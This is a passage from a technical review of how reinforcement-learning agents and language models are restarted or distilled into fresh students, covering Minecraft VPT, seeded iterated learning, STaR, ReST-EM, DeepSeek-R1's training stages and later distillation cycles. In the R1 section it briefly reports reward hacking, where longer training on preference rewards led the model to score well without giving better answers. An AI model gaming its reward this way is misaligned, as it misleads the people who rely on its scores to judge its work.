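Other researchers kept the fading teacher term but started RL from the teacher's own weights instead of a fresh student, using the term to stop the agent from forgetting what it had learned before. The best-known example is an OpenAI agent for the video game Minecraft. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) first trained it to imitate people in about 70,000 hours of online video.

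The aim was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, which requires collecting wood, making tools, mining and smelting iron, and finding diamonds. The agent used a simulated mouse and keyboard. Collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, so an agent with a 50% chance of attacking at each step would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. Agents that started RL from random weights received almost no reward, even though every step towards the pickaxe carried one.

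Baker and colleagues started RL from the pretrained model and penalized the KL divergence from a frozen copy of that model to the agent's policy, the same direction as in kickstarting. This penalty replaced the usual entropy bonus. An agent that has no reason yet to prefer one action over another is more likely to get somewhere new by acting like a human player than by acting at random. The penalty's weight began at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% after each iteration, to about 0.027 after the run's roughly 4,000 iterations.

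| Starting point for RL | Teacher term | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | No | Almost no reward |
| Model pretrained on all the videos | Yes | Reward near 13; never smelts iron |
| The same model, after more training on early-game videos | Yes | Reward of 25; diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| The same early-game model | No | Stalls after 100,000 episodes; makes only basic wooden items |

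Human players who tried the same task made the pickaxe in 12% of episodes. The best agent completed the intermediate stage of making an iron pickaxe over 80% of the time, compared with 57% for the human players.

Better exploration alone might not have prevented the plateau in the last row of the table. The early-game model could already make planks and crafting tables, and RL reinforced those skills. Baker and colleagues think that it meanwhile lost skills it had learned from the videos but had not yet had a chance to use. By the time the agent got far enough to earn reward for a wooden pickaxe, it no longer knew how to make one. The teacher term preserves such skills until reward can reinforce them.

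The two early-game runs also had different learning rates. At the standard learning rate, the agent without the teacher term did not even learn to collect logs, so Baker and colleagues tried five rates and used the best, about a seventh of the standard one. They suspect the term also prevents harmful updates early in RL, when the critic, which starts untrained, still makes poor predictions. The comparison shows that the term was important for this agent, but not how much of its benefit came from preserving skills and how much from making training more stable.

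A later Minecraft project, *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023), fine-tuned the same pretrained model for smaller tasks, such as collecting sand. It used a similar fading term, starting at 0.1, and found the term important even though RL updated only the critic and small added modules, leaving most of the original weights unchanged. Freezing most of a network therefore does not guarantee that fine-tuning will preserve its behaviour.

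*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) makes the same argument about NetHack, a complex dungeon game in which every game has a new map. The paper treats kickstarting as one of several ways to retain a pretrained agent's knowledge during RL. NetHack has no fixed sequence of training stages, yet forgetting still occurs. Before fine-tuning, the researchers trained only the critic for 500 million steps and kept the rest of the network frozen, to avoid updating a good policy with estimates from an untrained critic.

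The teacher has different roles in these experiments. In XLand and AdA, the student was a new network that had to learn every skill again. In Minecraft and NetHack, the agent started with the skills and needed the teacher only to keep them. Success in Minecraft and NetHack is good evidence for using a fading teacher term, but not for starting from new weights.

*RL's Razor* (2025) offers a possible reason why penalising divergence prevents forgetting. In its experiments, the KL divergence between a fine-tuned model and its base model on the new task reliably predicted how much the model forgot of other tasks. In one test, a small network learned two image tasks and then trained further on only one of them. The relationship between KL divergence and forgetting of the other task was the same whether the further training used RL or supervised learning. By this rule, a student that exactly copied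 a teacher's behaviour on the new task would forget roughly as much as the teacher had, even if it started from the base model.

For large pretrained robot models, a teacher term may be unnecessary. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained such models with RL on one task after another, without any special protection against forgetting, and found that they forgot little. The models also kept their ability to learn new tasks, so the experiments give no sign that fresh students were needed. The updates used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that LoRA helps robot models keep their earlier abilities. But LoRA alone was not enough in *Simple Recipe Works*, where forgetting returned if any one of LoRA, the large pretrained model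 or RL on the model's own actions was removed.

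## 2020 to 2025: language models go back to the base model

Researchers first restarted language model training to keep the models writing normal language, not to get past a plateau. A model trained only on reward can lose grammar and word meanings that the reward does not depend on. In 2020, one method countered this by repeatedly returning to a copy of the model from before its latest training on the task. From 2022, methods for teaching models to reason began each round of training from the original pre-trained model. DeepSeek returned to its base model twice while building R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025.

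### Restarts against language drift

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, studied language drift in a translation game. One model, the sender, translates a French sentence into English, and a second model, the receiver, translates the English into German. Both first learn from human translations. They then train together on a task that scores only the German, so the English can drift into a private code. In earlier experiments of this kind, "is it a cat?" became "is cat?", and "an old teaching" came to mean "an old man".

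Seeded iterated learning counters the drift by repeating four steps:

1. Copy the current student to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher on the task for a limited number of steps.
3. Let the teacher write messages for many training sentences, always choosing its most probable next word.
4. Train the student, whose weights have not changed since step 1, to reproduce these messages.

The receiver then adapts to the new sender, and the next round begins. Each round discards the teacher's weights and keeps only what the student learned from the teacher's messages. The student continues from its own previous state rather than returning to the pre-trained model, which Lu and colleagues chose so that progress on the task would carry over.

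The idea comes from cognitive science research on how languages change as one generation teaches the next. A learner who hears a limited number of examples picks up regular patterns more easily than exceptions, so irregularities tend to disappear. Limiting the number of imitation steps is meant to have the same effect on the student.

The table gives results in BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Before training on the task, the German score was 15.7 and the English score 29.4. All results are averages of five runs.

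| Training on the task | Change in German score | Change in English score |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver only | +5.3 | None |
| Sender and receiver | +11.3 | −10.2 |
| Seeded iterated learning | +12.6 | Almost none |

Lu and colleagues also trained on the task and on human translations at the same time. With a small weight on the human translations, the German score rose by 11.8 points but the English drifted. Larger weights stopped the drift, but the German score ended 0.9 to 3.6 points below that of seeded iterated learning. Kickstarting with a fixed λ involves the same compromise. Seeded iterated learning avoids it by changing where each round starts, without changing the task's loss.

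The imitation step removed some of the drift. In most rounds, a separate language model assigned the student's English a higher probability than its teacher's. In a simpler game with an artificial language, long imitation did no harm when the student learned from the teacher's chosen words, but it lowered the student's language score when the student matched the teacher's full probabilities, because the student then copied the drift as well. Matching full probabilities had helped Furlanello and colleagues' image classifiers, but those students were supposed to keep everything their teachers had learned.

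The restarts worked only while they continued. When Lu and colleagues stopped them after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and went on with ordinary training, the English score soon fell sharply while the German score kept rising. A restart changes the weights but not the reward, so a habit that the reward encourages will tend to come back.

*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), a follow-up by the same group, reports that the method left models worse at predicting human-written text. Training on human data alongside the task avoided this problem but tended to collapse in its late stages. The follow-up combines the two methods to reduce both weaknesses.

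Elastic Reset, a method from 2023, restarts a model without imitation. During RL, it keeps a moving average of the model's weights, which lags behind the current weights. At regular intervals, it replaces the model's weights with the average and resets the average to the initial weights. The model moves only part of the way back, so it recovers quickly. Elastic Reset reached higher reward with less drift in the same number of steps. The tests included a small translation game, a task that rewarded positive film reviews, and a technical question-answering chatbot with 7 billion parameters. As in Liu, Wang and colleagues' partial resets, the reset preserves progress by keeping some of the trained weights, so it needs no teacher.

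### STaR and ReST-EM: every round from the original model

Language models solve many problems more reliably if they write out their reasoning before answering. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, wanted to train this skill with only a handful of human-written examples. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and repeated the following loop until accuracy stopped rising:

1. The current model writes reasoning and an answer for each training question, after seeing a few worked examples.
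2. If the answer is wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer as a hint.
3. A filter keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers and removes the hints from the questions.
4. SFT trains the original GPT-J on this collection, and the result becomes the current model.

Zelikman and colleagues return to the original model in step 4 to avoid overfitting. Their main experiments do not compare this with training one model continuously.

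STaR fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers, which is close to RL. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, wrong answers contribute nothing to the basic policy gradient, leaving only the SFT gradient on the correct ones. Each round fine-tunes the original model, so it also distils the previous round's model into a fresh student. DeepSeek later separated RL from distillation, running RL for thousands of steps before each distillation.

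On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, STaR reached 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for a GPT-J trained to answer without reasoning. GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% after training on answers alone. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, STaR raised accuracy from 5.8% to 10.7%.

New students did not prevent plateaus. Without hints, the loop stops improving once the model finds no new solutions, because a question it always gets wrong adds nothing to the training data. This is the problem of sparse rewards, which returning to GPT-J's original weights cannot solve. Hints sometimes helped, raising accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.8% to 72.5%, but they added only 0.6 points on GSM8K.

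Restarting also means that later rounds need more training, because each student has to relearn what earlier students could already do. Zelikman and colleagues began with 40 training steps and increased the number by 20% each round. On GSM8K, they capped it at 7,912 steps, which it reached in the thirtieth round.

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) applied a similar loop, called ReST-EM, to Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. In each round, the current model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, or 64 to each of 2,342 programming problems from the APPS dataset. An automatic check removed the incorrect solutions. The researchers kept at most ten solutions per problem, so that easy problems would not dominate, and used them to fine-tune the base model. They left out STaR's hints, which in early tests had produced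 many correct answers with faulty reasoning.

The "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a standard procedure that alternates between constructing a target distribution and fitting a model to it. Here the target for a solution y to problem x is

q(y|x) ∝ r(x, y) × p(y|x),

where p is the current model and r is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The target is therefore the current model's own distribution with the wrong solutions removed. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method 20% of the time, by another 5% of the time, and otherwise fails. The target gives the two methods 80% and 20%. A student that matched the target exactly would always solve this problem, and would prefer the same method as its teacher.

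If every student fits its target exactly, a lower bound on the log-probability of success cannot fall from one round to the next. This guarantee covers only the training problems. The target does not depend on the student's starting weights, so two students that matched it exactly would behave identically on those problems, though their starting weights can still affect how they behave on everything else.

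Singh and colleagues compared ReST-EM, which returns to the base model each round, with an earlier method, Reinforced Self-Training (ReST), which continues from the previous round's model. With a PaLM 2 model specialised for code, the two methods did about equally well on APPS. ReST-EM did substantially better on HumanEval, a set of programming problems that neither had trained on.

This comparison supports Singh and colleagues' reason for the restart, which was to limit overfitting and drift from the base model. It does not suggest that the continuously trained model had lost the ability to learn, since that model did as well on the training task. ITER showed a similar pattern in the game Climber, where it improved performance only on unfamiliar levels. However, the evidence is limited to one model and two benchmarks, and Singh and colleagues say that results may vary between fine-tuning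 runs and that repeating the runs would have cost too much. The continuously trained model had also been fine-tuned more in total on the same 2,342 problems, so the restarted model's shorter training history could explain the result without any special benefit from the base model's weights.

Overfitting can also pass from one student to the next through the data. In the second round on APPS, accuracy fell on both APPS and HumanEval while it continued to rise on the training problems. The students were new, but their examples came from a model that had already trained on these problems. Further rounds still helped on the larger MATH dataset, where the largest model scored 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many samples gave 40.3%, so repeating the loop was slightly better than collecting more data at once.

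Singh and colleagues also compared the model's solutions with human ones, using one solution for each of the same 5,000 or so questions, and found that the model learned more from its own. They suggest that its solutions are easier to learn from because they are closer to what it would naturally write. DeepSeek also took most of its reasoning examples from models, after first training a model by RL alone.

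### How DeepSeek built R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a process with three RL runs and two rounds of SFT. All of it builds on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token.

The first run, R1-Zero, applied GRPO directly to the base model. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions and earned reward for correct answers and for following a required format. Guo and colleagues skipped SFT because they suspected that human solutions, which often leave out checking and second thoughts, would limit what the model explored. Over 10,400 steps, pass@1 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

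R1-Zero could still improve late in the run. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. Some of the jump may have come from answers that the limit had previously cut off, but it shows that the length limit, which is not part of the weights, had been holding the model back. The model was also free to move away from the base model. The loss included only a weak KL penalty for diverging from a reference policy, and DeepSeek replaced that reference with the current model every 400 steps.

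R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. It was also weak at tasks such as writing because it had trained only on reasoning problems. DeepSeek therefore had R1-Zero write several solutions to each of thousands of problems and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then returned to the base model for the first time, using SFT on these cold-start examples to turn DeepSeek-V3-Base into a checkpoint called Dev1. Dev1 therefore learned from an edited version of R1-Zero's reasoning without inheriting its weights.

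A second RL run, focused on reasoning, turned Dev1 into Dev2. It used much the same settings as the first, plus a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly reduced coding performance.

**Second return to the base model.** DeepSeek next sampled several answers per problem from the checkpoint this RL run produced. It kept the correct answers, except those whose reasoning mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks. This rejection sampling produced about 600,000 examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 on other subjects, including writing, factual questions and translation, some of them from DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data.

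According to the training settings, DeepSeek fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base in both rounds of SFT, for two or three passes through the data. Dev3, the result of the second round, is therefore a fresh student rather than a continuation of Dev2. The supplement to the version that *Nature* published in September 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, also describes both R1 and R1-Zero as trained on top of DeepSeek-V3-Base. The main description mentions only that DeepSeek applied SFT "once more", without specifying the starting model.

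A third and final RL run of 1,700 steps turned Dev3 into R1. It combined the rule-based rewards for reasoning with reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking, in which the model scores well without giving better answers.

### What rose and fell at each stage

The scores below are from the version with the *Nature* results. They are percentages, except for the Codeforces rating.

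| Benchmark | R1-Zero (RL) | Dev1 (SFT of base) | Dev2 (RL) | Dev3 (SFT of base) | R1 (RL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
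| Codeforces (programming contests) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 43.2 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 68.9 | 74.1 | 83.8 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
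| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Dev1 was much better than R1-Zero at following instructions and answering open-ended requests, but worse at difficult mathematics and science. Guo and colleagues attribute this weakness to the small number of cold-start examples. Even so, training on those few thousand examples raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%, about 70% of the improvement that R1-Zero gained from 10,400 steps of RL.

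The second RL run raised most of the reasoning and coding scores and had little effect on instruction following. Dev2 gained 15 points on AIME and nearly 16 on CNMO, a Chinese competition, but it still scored below R1-Zero on both, and on GPQA Diamond. If restarting from the base model had let Dev2 escape a local optimum that limited R1-Zero on these problems, Dev2 should have scored higher than R1-Zero. The comparison does not show that restarting did harm either, because the two runs also differed in other ways, such as the language reward and the limit on answer length.

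The step from Dev2 to Dev3 comes closest to testing distillation into a fresh student. Before any further RL, Dev3 scored four points higher than Dev2 on AIME, a little over one problem out of 30. It did slightly better on most other reasoning and coding tests and slightly worse on MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro. DeepSeek had removed the teacher's wrong answers, and selection alone can make a student better than its teacher, as in ReST-EM. The largest coding gain, 19 points on Aider-Polyglot, has another explanation, since DeepSeek had added software engineering examples to the data.

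DeepSeek reports no control like the one in the AdA experiment. Such a control would continue training from Dev2's weights on the same 800,000 examples and then go through the same final RL. Without it, readers cannot tell from the scores how much the base model's weights contributed.

The final RL run mostly improved general usefulness, with gains of 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on ArenaHard. Guo and colleagues call the gains in mathematics and code marginal and attribute this to the extensive reasoning RL in earlier stages. Mathematics scores did rise by less than two points, but the Codeforces rating rose by 283, more than in any other step.

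R1 was far more useful than R1-Zero in general, but not clearly better at the hardest reasoning. It scored two points higher on AIME, but nine lower on CNMO and four lower on GPQA Diamond. It also took far fewer GPU hours to develop, with 41,000 for the later training and 5,000 for the SFT data, compared with about 101,000 for R1-Zero. As with kickstarting, this saving depends on already having a teacher.

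### DeepSeek's reasons

DeepSeek went beyond R1-Zero because the model's output was hard to read and mixed languages, and because its range of skills was narrow. Guo and colleagues say the cold-start data was primarily "product-driven". They found, for instance, that users prefer reasoning written in the first person singular, while R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns. None of these reasons involves a local optimum or a network that can no longer learn.

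DeepSeek discusses exploration as a reason to avoid SFT on human solutions. R1-Zero was supposed to find its own ways of reasoning, which DeepSeek could then pass on to other models. DeepSeek also allows that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond "the limitations of current human priors", so editing it for human readers could remove something useful.

DeepSeek lists the training settings without explaining why the second round of SFT started from the base model instead of Dev2. One plausible reason is that Dev2 had habits DeepSeek was trying to remove, which the base model didn't have. Another is that 800,000 examples were enough to teach the new student nearly everything DeepSeek wanted to keep, so there was little need for Dev2's weights. Both reasons would apply even if Dev2 had been learning well.

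### What the restart discards

A fresh start means something different for a language model than for a game agent. The weights of a model after RL can be written as

θ = θ_base + Δ,

where θ_base is the result of pre-training and Δ is everything that fine-tuning and RL have changed since. Going back to the base model sets Δ to zero. SFT on the teacher's answers then produces a new Δ that should lead to similar behaviour. Starting from random weights would discard θ_base as well.

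Most of what a language model can do comes from θ_base. DeepSeek-V3-Base had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 800,000 examples average about 5,400 tokens each, or 4.3 billion in total, roughly 0.03% as much text. That was enough to train a model to use the mathematics and two languages it had learned in pretraining, but too little to teach it those subjects from scratch.

The base model also makes the later RL possible. Its pre-training data included a large amount of mathematics, code and worked reasoning, which DeepSeek says lets it produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. By contrast, Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2, which is older and weaker than GPT-J, could not improve through STaR even on simple addition, because it produced too few correct solutions to learn from.

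For the same reason, a restart repairs less in a language model than in an agent that began by playing at random. In R1-Zero, RL made 10,400 updates to a network that was already capable. If RL changes the features of larger models as little as it did in the models that Nguyen and colleagues examined, returning to the base model removes few bad features. In that case, the large gains that AdA's second network made are a poor guide to what a language model would gain.

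Useful changes disappear along with harmful ones unless the training examples preserve them. Such a loss may explain R1-Zero's lead on CNMO, although the different rewards and answer limits could also account for it. A model may also fail to produce knowledge after SFT even though its starting weights contained it. On SimpleQA, which tests little-known facts that a model learns mainly in pre-training, Dev1 scored 17.8% and R1-Zero 30.3%, although both started from the same base model.

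Restarting from the base model does not remove faults that come from pre-training. Guo and colleagues suspect that R1-Zero mixed languages because most of the base model's training text was in English and Chinese. Besides restarting, DeepSeek filtered the examples and rewarded consistent language, but R1 may still reason and answer in English when a user writes in a language other than English or Chinese.

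## 2025 and 2026: repeating the cycle of RL and distillation

DeepSeek went back to its base model twice while building R1, each time for a different purpose. *GLM-4.5* (August 2025), a report by the Chinese company Zhipu AI on its 355-billion-parameter model, describes a cycle meant to be repeated. Zhipu used it to train agents that search the web and repair software. The company first ran RL on a cold-start model. Once the run reached a set number of steps or a plateau, Zhipu replaced the cold-start examples with the RL model's responses, ran SFT on those responses, and resumed RL on harder tasks. Zhipu's stated reason was that RL on agent tasks takes a long time, and a better starting model gets more out of each run.

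### The cycle as an algorithm

In general form, the cycle has five steps:

1. Run RL on the current model until progress stops or a step limit is reached.
2. Sample several answers to each problem from the trained model.
3. Discard the answers that fail a check, and problems that are too easy to teach anything.
4. Choose a student model and fine-tune it on the remaining answers.
5. Run RL on the student with harder problems, and return to step 2 when progress stops again.

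The stopping rule matters because a flat stretch may be temporary. Zhipu gives no numerical test for a plateau. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Tell*, stopped when neither training reward nor test performance had improved significantly for 30 steps. That is a short wait, given that R1-Zero was still improving after more than 8,000 steps. Developers can also try simpler remedies first. When reward levelled off in its reasoning runs, Zhipu raised the sampling temperature, which makes answers more varied. It chose the highest temperature that lowered performance on held-out problems by no more than 1%.

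Zhipu describes its filters most fully for a later SFT stage, which merges several expert models. It removed answers that were repetitive, too short, cut off or badly formatted, then checked the rest for correctness. Reward models scored answers to subjective questions, and agents' attempts had to use tools properly and reach the required end state. Dropping the half of the prompts that drew the shortest responses improved mathematics and science results by 2% to 4%, and sampling four responses to each remaining prompt added another 1% to 2%. As in ReST-EM, some of a student's gain can therefore come from selection alone.

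The amount of SFT varies widely. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples for R1, while Wu and colleagues made one pass through 588. With too little SFT, the student doesn't learn the teacher's skills, but too much can make it respond poorly to RL.

Harder problems become useful after SFT because the student now solves some of them. If distillation raises the success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 5%, the share of eight-answer groups that GRPO can learn from rises from 0.8% to 34%. Other problems become too easy for the student to learn from, so keeping the old problem set would waste much of the next run.

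Zhipu publishes no ablation of its cycle. It does not report scores after each round or compare the cycle with continued RL on the same harder tasks. The cycle combines better starting data, fine-tuning and harder tasks, so readers cannot tell from the final model's good results how much each contributed.

### Three restart points

Step 4 doesn't specify which model to fine-tune. After a cold start and then RL, the change Δ from the base model's weights has two parts, Δ_SFT from the cold start and Δ_RL from RL. Restarting from the base model discards both, restarting from the cold-start model discards only Δ_RL, and fine-tuning the plateaued model keeps both.

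| Restart point | What the student keeps | Example | SFT examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Pre-training | DeepSeek-R1's second return to the base | About 800,000 |
| Cold-start stage with better data | Pre-training, perhaps also the first cold start | *GLM-4.5*'s agents | Not reported |
| Plateaued model | All earlier training | Wu and colleagues' mathematics model | 588 |

Zhipu's description could mean either of two procedures. "Substituting the original cold-start data" suggests that Zhipu repeated the cold start from the model that preceded it, in which case the student would inherit no more from earlier rounds than one restarted from the base. But Zhipu also describes improving the cold-start model, which could mean training its existing weights further. In both cases, the student does not inherit the weight changes from RL.

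Restarting from the base model is the most thorough option, but it needs enough examples to restore every skill worth keeping. Fine-tuning the plateaued model needs far fewer examples because they only have to add the missing skills. But if the plateaued model's weights have lost plasticity, the student trained from them starts with the same problem.

A fair comparison would fine-tune all three starting models on the same answers, give them the same further RL, and include a fourth run that just continued RL. None of the systems in this section provides that comparison, because each pairs one restart point with its own data and training recipe.

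### Specialists distilled into one model

Developers also use distillation to combine several RL runs. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek fine-tuned a separate specialist model for each domain from the same base checkpoint, then trained each specialist with large-scale RL. The domains included mathematics, programming, logical reasoning and three kinds of agent task. DeepSeek used the specialists to generate the training data for the final model, then trained that model with RL on all the domains together for thousands of steps.

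This resembles the merged game-playing networks of 2015, with RL added after the merger. Training the specialists separately keeps the domains from interfering with one another. DeepSeek then combined reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single RL stage, because training on them in sequence can make a model forget the earlier ones.

DeepSeek says, without giving figures, that models trained on the specialists' data performed only marginally worse than the specialists, and that further RL effectively closed the gap. Even if both claims are true, the student would only have caught up with its teachers, which is a weaker result than improving beyond the point where the teachers plateaued. DeepSeek also doesn't report a run that used the same amount of compute for mixed RL from the start, without specialists. That comparison would show whether training separate specialists first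 was worthwhile.

Zhipu combined this approach with its agent cycle. It trained experts in reasoning, agent tasks and general chat, using the agent cycle to train one of them. To make the final model, it returned to the base model and fine-tuned it on millions of examples, many of them written by the experts.

Later systems keep the specialists but change the student or how it is trained. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists that teach a single model after it has been trained with RL in many domains. In *InfiX-V1* (2026), the student starts as a weighted combination of several SFT models, which is not one of the three options above. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the mixed RL stage with on-policy distillation, in which the specialists score text that the student generates.

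### Training hard on one batch, then distilling

RL normally uses each batch of answers for only a few updates, because the policy soon differs from the one that generated them. In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) instead ran dozens of updates on a fixed batch of 16 answers to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy rose quickly, but the policy also changed in ways that did not improve accuracy, so they used the resulting policy only as a teacher. The student starts from the weights that generated the batch and learns from the teacher while staying close to its starting policy.

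In symbols, the aim is a student S that minimises D(S‖T) while keeping D(S‖S₀) below a limit ε, where T is the teacher and S₀ is the student before distillation. In practice, each token in the stored answers gets the advantage

log(T(a)/S₀(a)).

Before normalisation, a token's advantage is +0.69 if the aggressive training doubled the token's probability and −0.69 if the training halved it. As in PPO, clipping stops the update from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion. In the repeated runs, distillation also ended after only ten steps, so clipping and early stopping both enforce the limit on drift.

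The main experiment started with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that was not a base model in the sense used here, because it had already been trained to reason. The scores below are average accuracies on three problem sets, one from AIME and two from HMMT, another American mathematics competition.

| Batch | Teacher | Student | Student's KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
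| Before training | – | 67.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 73.8 | 71.1 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 75.6 | 73.6 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 77.2 | 76.4 | 0.037 |

Each student after the first started from the previous one, so the method undoes the drift from one batch at a time and never returns to the original model.

More aggressive training on a second batch barely improved the first teacher, which went from 73.8 to 74.0. The same kind of training raised its student from 71.1 to 75.6. The student had a quarter of the teacher's drift, so this supports the claim that unnecessary drift makes later training less productive. An earlier checkpoint of the teacher, with about half the teacher's drift, fell from 70.6 to 68.4 on the second batch.

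This is a better control than Zhipu or DeepSeek provides, though Chen and colleagues report only one run for each case. They also selected models on one of the two HMMT sets, but leaving that set out widens the gap between the two models from 1.6 points to 2.1, so selection does not explain it. The comparison is weaker evidence about ordinary RL, which uses fresh answers and drifts differently. They tried GRPO with fresh answers on the original model, and its score on the selection set rose from 56.0 to 57.2 after 25 steps, then fell to 53.2 after 50. Fifty steps are too few to show a permanent plateau.

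By the fourth batch, aggressive training no longer produced a clearly better teacher, and distilling from it brought no improvement. Chen and colleagues instead computed that batch's advantages by comparing the new teacher with the much weaker student from batch 1, which rewards the current student for moving away from an older policy. The current student's score rose to 79.3, and its answers became much longer.

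Batches 5 and 6 used a teacher that had been deliberately damaged by training without a limit on drift, which pushed its token probabilities towards 0 or 1. In a separate test over five competitions, such a teacher scored 36.4, against 68.5 for the original model. The advantages came from the difference between an early, even more disrupted checkpoint and the final one. Training on them still raised the original model to 71.1 in that test, and in the repeated runs it took the student to 80.6 by the sixth batch. The student was learning from the direction in which a bad policy had changed and no longer copying a better one, so these later gains are not evidence for distillation in the ordinary sense.

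### Problems that the plateaued model never solves

Rejection sampling cannot produce examples for a problem if every sampled answer is wrong. Wu and colleagues addressed this case in November 2026 with a method called Self-Steered Reasoner. They ran RL on Qwen3-8B until it met their criterion for a plateau, then sampled 64 answers to each problem in a difficult set. All 64 answers were wrong for 197 of the problems.

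A person or a stronger model could write solutions to these problems, but Wu and colleagues had the plateaued model repair its own attempts, with help from reference solutions:

1. The model compares a failed attempt with the reference solution and writes a hint that explains the error without giving the answer.
2. The method finds points in the attempt where the hint would most change the model's next token, and picks one of the top ten at random.
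3. It keeps the attempt up to that point and lets the model continue with the hint.
4. A checker tests the result. If it is wrong, the new attempt goes back to step 1, for up to four rounds.

During step 3, the model may only choose tokens that would have a probability above 2% without the hint. Suppose four tokens would normally have probabilities of 70%, 25%, 4% and 1%, and the hint changes these to 5%, 15%, 20% and 60%. The method excludes the last token and rescales the others to 12.5%, 37.5% and 50%. The hint can thus make unlikely tokens more likely, but not those the model would almost never choose by itself.

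This restriction reduced the share of correct continuations in a single round from 69% to 6%. Repeated repair makes up for much of the loss. With up to 64 continuations per problem, the method solved 147 of the 197 problems. Using the same budget for one repair of each of 64 failed attempts solved 102, and doubling the number of ordinary samples to 128 solved only one.

Wu and colleagues took four solutions to each of the 147 problems, repeating solutions where they had fewer than four. They fine-tuned the plateaued model for one pass on these 588 examples and resumed RL with the original settings. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2025, AIME 2026 and the February 2026 HMMT.

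| Training after the plateau | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Continued RL | 61.9 | 52.2 |
| SFT on Self-Steered Reasoner's solutions, then RL | 66.8 | 57.4 |
| SFT on solutions written with the reference in view, then RL | 62.0 | 47.7 |
| SFT on solutions from Hinted Decode, then RL | 62.8 | 49.6 |
| SFT on solutions from DAIL, then RL | 57.1 | 44.6 |
| SFT on text from DASD, then RL | 52.1 | 48.6 |

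Hinted Decode, DAIL and DASD are other ways of using reference solutions to make training text. On the smaller model, all four rival datasets gave worse results than continued RL. On the larger model, two of them did, and both of those results were below the model's score of 58.8 before any RL. DASD's poor result is unsurprising because its text had broken down into repetition. The other three datasets for Qwen3-8B helped less than Self-Steered Reasoner even though they covered more problems, with four correct solutions to each of the 197.

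The likely reason is that the rival methods' solutions relied on the hint to reach the answer. They contained phrases such as "according to the hint" between 22 and 39 times per solution on average, compared with about once in 67 solutions for Self-Steered Reasoner. A student that imitates such text learns to rely on a hint that it will not have. A correct final answer therefore does not guarantee a useful training example when the teacher had extra information.

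The result is good evidence that a plateaued model can resume improving without a restart. Self-Steered Reasoner fine-tuned the old weights, so they could evidently still learn, and the plateau was at least partly due to a lack of successful examples. Wu and colleagues did not fine-tune the original Qwen3-8B on the same 588 solutions, so the result provides little evidence about fresh students. The model also did not improve from its own successes alone, since the reference solutions supplied information that continued RL did not get from its rewards.

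Wu and colleagues report the best checkpoint for each method, chosen by its scores on the same three benchmarks. This somewhat inflates every score and favours methods whose performance peaks briefly. The gain of about five points on both models is probably too large for this selection to explain entirely. The comparison also leaves out the computation used for the search, which continued RL did not need.

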